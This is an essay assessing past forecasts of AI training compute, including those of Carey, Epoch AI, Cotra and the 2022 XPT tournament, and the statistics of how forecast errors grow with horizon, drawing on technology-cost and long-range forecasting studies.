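Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Compute per training run was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of a run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He inverted a rate. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens his results by less than a tenth.) Amazon and Google each had a research budget of about $20 billion a year, and if one of them spent all of it on a single run, the trend could last 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain the trend for five to six years by spending $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialised chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add another three or four years. Carey described all of these as upper bounds. Ten times as much money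 would extend the trend by only about a year, so the results depend little on the exact spending limit.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had recently told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Carey called this prediction bold because private companies would have dropped out by then.

Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of continuing the trend from the rates Google charged to rent out its AI chips. A training run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Even if computing prices halved every two years, the cost would exceed GDP by May 2027. The supply of chips was a second limit, since by December 2025 a single model would occupy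 every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The third was the traffic between processors, since the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already done so.

Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation in 2022 with its own, larger dataset, in which training compute doubled every six months. It estimated that fast growth could last another 8 years if hardware improved slowly, 12 if it improved moderately and 18 if it improved fast, and gave these cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. Carey had found that fast growth could end as early as 2022. Most of the difference comes from the slower growth rate in Epoch AI's data, since compute that grows more slowly takes longer to reach the same ceiling.

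Epoch AI projected 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. This was probably sound for the start of the year, since the largest known model in May 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10²⁵. But Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used more than three times the top of the range. For 2050, the median was 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, nearly 2,000 times Nesov's later projection, and the range ran from 6 × 10³¹ to 7 × 10³⁸. Epoch AI presented these numbers as extrapolations of past trends, not as its best guess.

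### A slowdown that had already happened

The forecasters were right that the pace had to end and only partly wrong that a slowdown was near, because one had already come before most of them wrote. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet in 2017, and GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much in 2020, so the record for training compute had only doubled in two and a half years. Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date, and suggested that the slowdown might have begun.

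Including AlphaGo Zero makes the slowdown look sharper than it was. Most of its compute went into simulating the games it trained on, and Epoch AI excludes it and a sister system from its preferred estimate. Including both lowers estimated growth since 2018 from a factor of 4.2 a year to 3.3. The earlier growth also looks slower in larger datasets. Epoch AI later found that compute for the ten largest models of their time grew by a factor of 6.9 a year between 2010 and mid-2020. Part of the apparent fall from a factor of 11 a year to 4 or 5 therefore comes from better measurement of the earlier years.

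The slowdown also came long before any of the predicted limits could have caused it. Around 2018, the largest run cost about $10 million, 2,000 times less than Carey thought a company could afford. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers had been using far less hardware than was available and were catching up. Once they passed about 10²² FLOP, they needed dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer. If that is right, the forecasters were right that the trend would end but wrong about why, and their estimates of how much companies would pay have not been properly tested.

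Carey's forecast misled readers about the growth rate that would follow. Carey thought Moore's law might become the main driver again, with experiments growing slowly from then on. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold, or 4.3-fold a year. Moore's law would have produced only six- to eightfold growth over the whole period. A forecast that a trend will end is of little use to someone planning a data centre unless it also gives the growth rate that will follow.

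Lohn and Musser were more careful than their headline suggests. They expected compute to keep growing and thought the trend would probably slow rather than stop abruptly. They also estimated that GPT-4 would need at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate, although they had defined GPT-4 as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters. They estimated that a training run about ten times larger would cost over $2 billion, which they called affordable for a nation-state. Three and a half years later, a private company trained Grok 4 with slightly more compute than that.

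Their policy advice depended more heavily on the slowdown. They recommended that governments focus on attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute. Spending on researchers may have been worthwhile anyway, but a government that neglected compute in 2022 because it expected a slowdown would have done so just before the largest build-out so far.

### Cotra's missed parameter

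Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Her estimates came from biology and ranged from the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime to everything that animal nervous systems computed during evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that her forecasting model gave a 46% probability that the compute would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

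Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), relying on John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Spending and price-performance were close to the forecast. Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result, was much faster than forecast, at about 200% a year rather than about 30%.

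Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Alexander reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Because the same figure appears for both measured physical compute and forecast effective compute, the gap between forecast and outcome may not be exact. If the figures are right, the gap compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

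Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for almost a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

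Cotra's forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion holds up reasonably well. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for the largest run of 2023. If costs then grew 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, the rates Epoch AI has measured, the largest run of 2025 cost between $375 million and $735 million. That is below Cotra's figure, but a forecast made five years ahead could have missed by much more. She also expected spending to double only every 2.5 years from 2025 on, and that slowdown has not shown up so far.

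Some critics reply that Alexander blamed the wrong parameter and that the real error was overestimating the compute required. They point out that lowering this estimate alone also brings Cotra's median date to about 2030. The date depends heavily on this estimate. In Epoch AI's 2022 projection, with no allowance for better algorithms, training compute would pass the lowest of Cotra's biological estimates in August 2030, the middle one in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. Alexander answers that the extremes cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible estimate, based on the human brain, barely changes the result. His critics object that averaging estimates that have little to do with AI can give a sensible number by luck.

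The two explanations don't rest on equally good evidence. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress, at least on particular tasks, but nobody will know how much compute a transformative model needs until one exists. The two corrections are also hard to combine. Suppose the requirement was low enough for developers to reach it in 2030 on Cotra's inputs, with effective compute growing 3.6 times a year from 2020. At 10.7 times a year, they would have reached it in about 2025, and transformative AI has not arrived. Critics who accept the measured rate must therefore assume a higher requirement or an obstacle other than compute.

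A second objection concerns reasoning models, which since 2024 have used extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the report, had expected new methods to make such calculations obsolete, and some of his supporters count reasoning models as an example. Alexander thinks the change is too small to count. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late a date to rely on. Cotra's model put the probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030 at only 8%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain trends such as algorithmic progress.

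### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests) and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Several questions covered the same inputs as Cotra's model, and Hadshar compared the answers. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's measurements.

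| Quantity | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (from 2025) | 7 to 9 months |
| Time for compute prices to halve | 4.1 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (from 2025) | 1.7 to 2.6 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.6 years (2024–2030) | 2 to 3.5 years (from 2025) | About 9 months |

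The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, while she allowed for the discounts that large companies get, and its question on algorithms covered only image recognition. The measured rates also cover recent years, not the decades ahead. Even with these caveats, the spending forecast was already too low in 2023. The experts' median for 2024, $60 million, was no higher than the estimate for the year before. The superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years also implies that they expected the largest run of 2050 to cost about $300 million, an amount developers probably passed in 2025.

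The teams' written arguments help explain this. Teams noted that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that language models were running short of text. One team cited Carey's calculation, reasoned that the 2018 trend would require a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's budget, and concluded that costs had flattened. Carey had shown only that growth of 11 times a year could not last, but the team took this as a reason to expect hardly any growth, even though companies could still easily afford growth of three times a year.

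Participants underestimated AI's abilities as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
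| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, against 0.25 for a constant answer of 50%. However, these four results stood out because they were surprising. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the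 air as the machines actually did.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. Both rules benefited from questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. For compute, the two rules produced very different forecasts, and the tournament's spending forecasts were much closer to no change than to the trend.

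*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. The results so far do little to help judge that date, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute expects more of the questions to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%. The Institute also announced plans for a panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress over time.

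At least one prominent forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In early 2026, its writers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted when they weighted each category of prediction equally, and 75% when they weighted each prediction equally. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which suggests that compute kept closer to the scenario's schedule than the rest. The writers were grading their own work, but they had published specific numbers in advance, which limits how generous they could be.

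### Forecasts that cannot be scored

Some compute forecasts may be impossible to score reliably because developers no longer publish enough about their training runs. Lohn and Musser could not calculate the training compute of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021, because its developers had disclosed the number of chips but not how long they ran. By 2024, Epoch AI had no compute estimate for many notable models. In November 2026, the largest run on its list was still Grok 4, from July 2025. A developer may well have completed a larger run since then without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate its compute, so the list alone isn't enough to tell whether growth has stopped or companies have stopped reporting it.

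Cotra's spending forecast is also hard to check because it covered all completed runs, including those companies keep private. In 2020 she guessed that the largest unreleased or proprietary model had used two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar, a large game-playing system from DeepMind. A similar gap between public and private runs could determine whether her forecast for 2025 was nearly right or even too low.

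Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A training run used to have a clear beginning and end, but developers now keep training existing models, use other models to generate their data, and devote more compute to answering users' questions. In an invented example, a company has 100 units of compute one year and uses 20 for its largest training run. The next year it has 300 units but uses only 15 for its largest run, because more goes to experiments, generated data and answers. Its largest run has shrunk by a quarter while its total compute has tripled, so a forecast of training compute would be badly wrong even if it had predicted the company's spending on chips perfectly.

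Rules for counting compute can change the result even for old models. Lohn and Musser excluded the compute used to prepare or generate data. Their rule, if applied strictly, would exclude most of AlphaGo Zero's compute, but the OpenAI trend they extrapolated included that compute. One tournament team doubted that the term "single AI experiment" would still make sense in 2050, since developers might gradually improve long-lived models. If so, the question about the most expensive experiment of that year will have no clear answer.

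For a compute race, total compute is usually better to forecast. It covers everything the rivals can do with their chips, and outsiders can estimate it from chip sales and data centre power supply. But almost all the forecasts from 2018 to 2022 were about the largest single training run. Converting them into forecasts of total compute would require knowing what share of its chips each company used for its largest run, which few companies disclose.

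## How error grows with the horizon

A forecast that extends a growth trend can miss because of yearly noise, a wrongly estimated growth rate or a wrong model. Yearly noise is the variation in growth around its average, for example when a large data centre opens in January instead of December. A growth rate estimated from a few noisy years will be somewhat off, and that error recurs in every year of the forecast. The model is wrong if growth does not follow a steady trend, perhaps because spending reaches a ceiling.

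Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the error from noise grows only with the square root of the horizon, while the error from a wrong rate grows in proportion to the horizon. No general rule describes the error from a wrong model, and better data about the trend may not reduce it. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the cost of electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), compared several defensible models of how costs fall as producers gain experience. The models gave materially different projections even when they assumed the same learning rate.

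### A formula for noise and a wrong rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the first two kinds of error. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and n is a shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent in this random walk model, so a year of unusually fast progress also lowers the cost in all later years. The more common method fits a straight line through the logarithms and assumes that each shock disappears the next year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

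Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it for τ years. The forecast error is then τ times the error in the drift, plus the sum of τ future shocks. The future shocks have a variance of τσ². The average of m past changes has a variance of σ²/m, which becomes τ²σ²/m once the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add up:

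variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Error from a wrong rate equals error from future noise when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the data m. With ten years of data, a wrong rate therefore adds more error than future noise at any horizon beyond ten years.

The same formula works for a quantity that grows. In an example with invented numbers, σ is 0.2 in base-10 logarithms and m is 10. If compute grew fourfold a year on average, this σ would put annual growth between 2.5-fold and 6.3-fold in about two-thirds of years. The table gives one standard deviation of the error as a factor.

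| Horizon (years) | Noise alone | Wrong rate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 18 | 35 |
| 25 | 10 | 38 | 74 |

The outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling within one standard deviation of the central forecast. At 5 years, that means within a factor of 3.5 in either direction. At 25 years, the factor is 74, so the top of the range is about 5,500 times the bottom. Fifty years of data would reduce the 25-year factor to 17, and even knowing the true growth rate would only reduce it to 10.

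These figures assume that the forecaster knows σ. If the forecaster estimates σ from the same m changes, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For m = 10, this raises the error factor at 25 years from 74 to about 130. For m = 3, the expression is infinite, so the formula cannot give a finite standard error for a forecast based on Epoch AI's price-performance rate of 1.49 times a year, which covers only three years.

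Small disagreements about growth rates also lead to large differences in forecasts over time. Nesov's two growth rates, 1.4 and about 1.55 times a year, give forecasts that differ by a factor of 1.7 after 5 years. After 20 years, compute has grown about 840-fold at the lower rate and about 6,400-fold at the higher one. Past data may not settle such a disagreement. At the noise level in the example, a forecaster would need about 80 years of data for the gap between 1.4 and 1.55 to be twice the standard error of the estimated rate.

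### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances, food and DNA sequencing. Most of the records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The researchers kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, which excluded crude oil and nuclear electricity, among others. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

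The researchers divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could compare technologies as different as transistors and beer. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. They also shrank as expected when the researchers used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts for independent shocks.

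Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to correlated noise, which makes a year of fast progress more likely to follow another one, so that shocks reinforce each other more often than they cancel out. Part of this correlation may come from averaging costs over each year, which can create correlation even when the underlying shocks are independent. In their extended model, each year's shock is a new part plus a fraction θ of the previous year's new part. Setting θ = 0.63 reproduced the observed errors well across all horizons. In the example above, this would leave the one-year error almost unchanged but raise the factor at 5 years from 3.5 to 5.2 and at 25 years from 74 to about 320.

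The researchers chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only 0.25, but they point out that records this short give poor estimates. The higher value may also make up for something the model leaves out, such as growth rates that change over time.

The evidence at long horizons is also thinner than it looks from the number of forecasts. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for a 20-year forecast, and the 79-year record for US milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference, but reweighting cannot add independent 20-year periods. They also selected the 53 technologies using the complete records, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would keep falling, but their results did not depend much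 on which technologies they included.

One forecast of solar panel prices, made as a demonstration, used 33 yearly price changes. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and the central forecast was a further fall of roughly four-fifths between 2013 and 2030. The forecast still included a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Whether stated ranges are wide enough

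Many published forecasts give ranges that are far too narrow. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a yearly outlook with a central forecast and several high and low scenarios. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009, with actual outcomes for 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. At horizons of two to nine years, only 14% of the outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The agency does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, however, and it usually changes only one or a few assumptions at a time.

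Kaack and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of the agency's past errors at each horizon and put a normal distribution of that width around the new forecast. These distributions scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. For oil prices, one standard deviation was a factor of about 1.25 at one year, 1.8 at five years and 2.6 at ten. The method needs a long record. The energy outlooks go back to 1982, but checkable forecasts of AI compute go back only to about 2018 and come from different organisations using different methods.

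Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, write that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from experts and four statistical models with the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some models extended cost trends over time, and others related costs to installed capacity. CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost than the experts' ranges. The models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.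 Six technologies and a horizon of at most ten years are too little to show that models are generally better. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also mostly narrower than the models'.

Both the experts and the models underestimated progress, and their median forecasts of 2019 costs were too high in five of the six cases. Verdolini and her co-authors think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, caused by government policies and by social and market forces. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error beyond about 11 years, when progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Correcting a compute forecast for the direction of past errors would therefore be risky. When Kaack and colleagues tried this with the energy outlooks, it made the central forecast worse for 16 of the 18 quantities.

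For horizons beyond 20 years, economic history offers longer records than technology does. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series from up to 18 countries, each covering about 150 years. They started with 48 years of data and forecast each variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with a 68% prediction interval for each forecast. They then moved forward one year and repeated this.

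The table covers the 92 series that tend to return to a long-run average, such as economic growth, inflation and population growth. It gives the median share of outcomes inside the interval for three of the six models tested.

| Assumption about yearly values | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average with independent noise | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Deviations from the average fade gradually | 70% | 66% | 54% |
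| Values wander without returning to an average | 95% | 98% | 100% |

A model that gives a growth rate a constant average and independent noise is the same as Farmer and Lafond's random walk before they added correlation. Its intervals were much too narrow, and the problem grew with the horizon. The model still worked at ten years for economic growth, productivity growth and stock returns, where growth in one year hardly predicts growth in the next, but it did badly for more persistent variables such as inflation. Letting deviations from the average fade gradually made the typical interval about 1.4 times as wide at 10 years and 1.5 times at 25, which brought median coverage close to 68%. Letting growth drift without returning to an average made the intervals far too wide.

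Results varied widely around the medians. With gradually fading deviations, 53% or less of the 25-year outcomes fell inside the interval in a quarter of the samples, and 78% or more did in another quarter. Lunsford and West concluded that some models are reasonably well calibrated up to 25 years, but none is at 50 years. Even 150 years of data contain at most four separate 25-year test periods per series, or two 50-year periods. Researchers have measured AI training compute only since about 2010, which is too short a record for even one 25-year test.

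### Growth rates that change

The error formula assumes that the true growth rate is constant and that the only error comes from measuring it. If the rate itself drifts, errors grow faster than the formula predicts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average growth factor shifts up or down by about 5% each year, a standard deviation of 0.02 in base-10 logarithms. In the earlier example, the error at 5 years would rise only from a factor of 3.5 to 3.7, but the error at 25 years would rise from a factor of 74 to about 245. These figures don't include the additional error that arises because an average over the past ten years lags behind a changing rate.

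A structural break, a sudden change in the process behind the trend, can cause much larger errors. If breaks have a 5% chance of happening each year, a ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing none. A forecaster using such a record would see only ordinary noise and underestimate σ, even though the next 25 years would have a 72% chance of containing at least one break. Forecasters are also most likely to trust a trend after a calm period like this.

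Nesov's projection contains a break of this kind: the compute of the largest training system grows by a factor of 3.55 a year until spending levels off, then by 1.4 a year. If this happened five years into a 25-year forecast, extending the old trend would overestimate final compute by a factor of about 120 million. With the σ and m of the earlier example, that error is more than four standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 100,000 under a normal distribution. The formula gives this slowdown almost no probability because it doesn't account for company budgets, which suggest that the slowdown will happen.

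Farmer and Lafond partly answer this objection. Several of their 53 cost records contain clear structural breaks, so the errors they measured already include the effect of breaks. They concluded that breaks in technology costs are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This supports basing ranges on errors from many technologies over many decades, but not taking σ from a single decade of AI data or assuming that breaks in spending are as mild as breaks in costs. A forecaster who thinks a break is possible should give it a probability and forecast that case separately.

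### From falling costs to rising compute

The results on falling costs apply most directly to the price-performance of chips, which is the inverse of a unit cost. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. In their fitted line, the size of the fluctuations, σ, equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, with σ and the improvement both in natural logarithms. Growth by a factor of 1.4 a year is an improvement of 0.34, which gives a σ of about 0.28, between the values for transistors (0.24) and DRAM memory chips (0.38).

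This gives a rough range for the flat-spending case in Nesov's projection, where compute grows 1,600-fold between 2028 and 2050. With 20 years of past data and θ = 0.63, one standard deviation over 22 years is a factor of about 13, which gives a range of about 130-fold to 20,000-fold. Constant growth rates between 1.2 and 1.56 times a year give a similar range, from 55-fold to 18,000-fold. A set of scenarios that looks wide may therefore cover little more than one standard deviation on each side. The one-standard-deviation range assumes that chips keep improving when spending is flat.

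This method is harder to apply to spending. Farmer and Lafond studied only unit costs, and their volatility estimates have no obvious counterpart for the budgets of a few companies. Amazon alone accounts for more than a quarter of the $828 billion that five US companies expect to invest in 2026, so one board's decision can noticeably change the total. Companies also watch each other and respond to the same investors, so one is less likely to cut spending while another increases it.

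A random walk also leaves out the ceiling on spending. Applying the example's factor of 74 to spending of $828 billion a year would give a range from $11 billion to $61 trillion. The upper end is roughly what all the world's workers earn in a year. The lower end is extreme but possible, since companies can stop buying chips. A range for spending should therefore extend proportionally further below the central forecast than above it, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

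Errors in spending and price-performance may also be linked. The logarithm of compute is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the variance of its error is

var(compute) = var(spending) + var(price-performance) + 2 × cov(spending, price-performance)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two errors move together. As an illustration, let one standard deviation be a factor of 10 for spending and 5 for price-performance. If the errors are independent, the factor for compute is about 17. If their correlation is 0.5, it is about 30. A positive correlation seems more likely over decades, because a long fall in AI spending would also reduce the money for chip research. The correlation could be negative over a few years, if companies respond to slow chip progress by buying more chips. A forecaster who multiplies separate ranges for the two factors has to choose a value for this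 correlation, and leaving it out amounts to choosing zero.

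## The record of forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead

Cost records and economic statistics show how forecast errors grow for quantities measured every year. A forecast about an AI race in 2050 also includes claims that no annual data cover, such as that a technology will exist, that a particular country will have it, or that two governments will still be rivals. The evidence on such claims comes from a handful of studies in which researchers scored old predictions.

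### Why old forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed these studies in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts when it decides on grants. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them. He considered scoring some old forecasts himself but decided the results would not be worth the effort. He then commissioned a new study from one of the research teams, but its results were also hard to learn from.

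Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another prediction from that year was a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored because it gives a measurable level and a date.

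Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked if nobody collected the relevant data. One forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers found two sources to check it against, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts of training compute already have this problem because developers have stopped publishing the figures.

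Few of the old forecasts included probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies also have no baseline to show how hard the predictions were, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises later checked the forecasts. Hardly any study could identify why some forecasts did better than others. A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Some of the best evidence on forecasting skill comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project covered only the next one to six months.

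### Predicting that a technology will exist

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts from industry and universities rate each prediction on a five-point scale. He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", the second-best grade. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The best-rated predictions included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

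Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these predictions, which Muehlhauser takes as their level of confidence. He supports this reading with the book's second list, which contains 25 "less likely" possibilities that they gave odds between one in six and five in six. They must have thought the first 100 more likely than that. If they had stated 92% for every prediction, their Brier score would have been 0.47, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. However, they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they may have been less sure than they sound.

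Accuracy depended heavily on the field. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Albright found about 80% of the predictions on computing and communication correct, but less than about half in all other fields. He attributed the difference to computers and communication equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

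Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored forecasts from the 1990s of what military technology would be like in 2020. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that made specific technical predictions for that year, and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an army project and a novel. They extracted 81 statements from these, leaving out vague ones and removing the forecasters' caveats.

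Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), choosing those in their own fields. A statement was entirely true if, anywhere in the world, such a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Where the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing one and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The overall accuracy depends on what counts as correct:

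| What counts as a correct forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 76% |
| Rated more than half true | 73% |
| Rated at least half true | 81% |
| Names a line of research that has advanced and still attracts investment | 89% |

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, summarise the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition. A stricter definition gives 73%, calculated from counts in their earlier study. The 89% figure is the least informative, because a forecast can pass that test even if the system it describes does not exist.

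Forecasts about information technology did better than those about other technologies, as Albright also found with different forecasts from a different decade. The average rating was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Forecasts about sensors did best, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets did worst, at 0.50.

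The overall score is harder to interpret. There is no baseline for how many of the 81 statements an informed officer in 1995 would have considered obvious. The judges worked for an army whose own project was among the sources, and Kott and Perconti ran a laboratory that depends on long-term research budgets. But the judges scored the forecasts about two years before 2020, which probably made the score slightly too low.

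Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. An army planner in 1999 could not have used a good average for the whole list to decide which of them to believe. The study also did not count technologies that arrived but that none of the five sources had predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee.

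### Predicting when it will arrive

A forecast of the year something will arrive can be too early or too late, while a forecast that it will exist by a certain year is wrong only if it doesn't exist by then. In 2013, Fye and colleagues scored forecasts that named the year of arrival. Kott and Perconti report that they counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. About 38% succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at horizons of 11 years or more.

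In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI forecast a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2035. The horizon is ten years, so under this rule the cluster would have to appear between 2032 and 2038. If a company finished one in 2030, the forecast of the date would fail, but a forecast that such a cluster would exist by 2035 would be correct.

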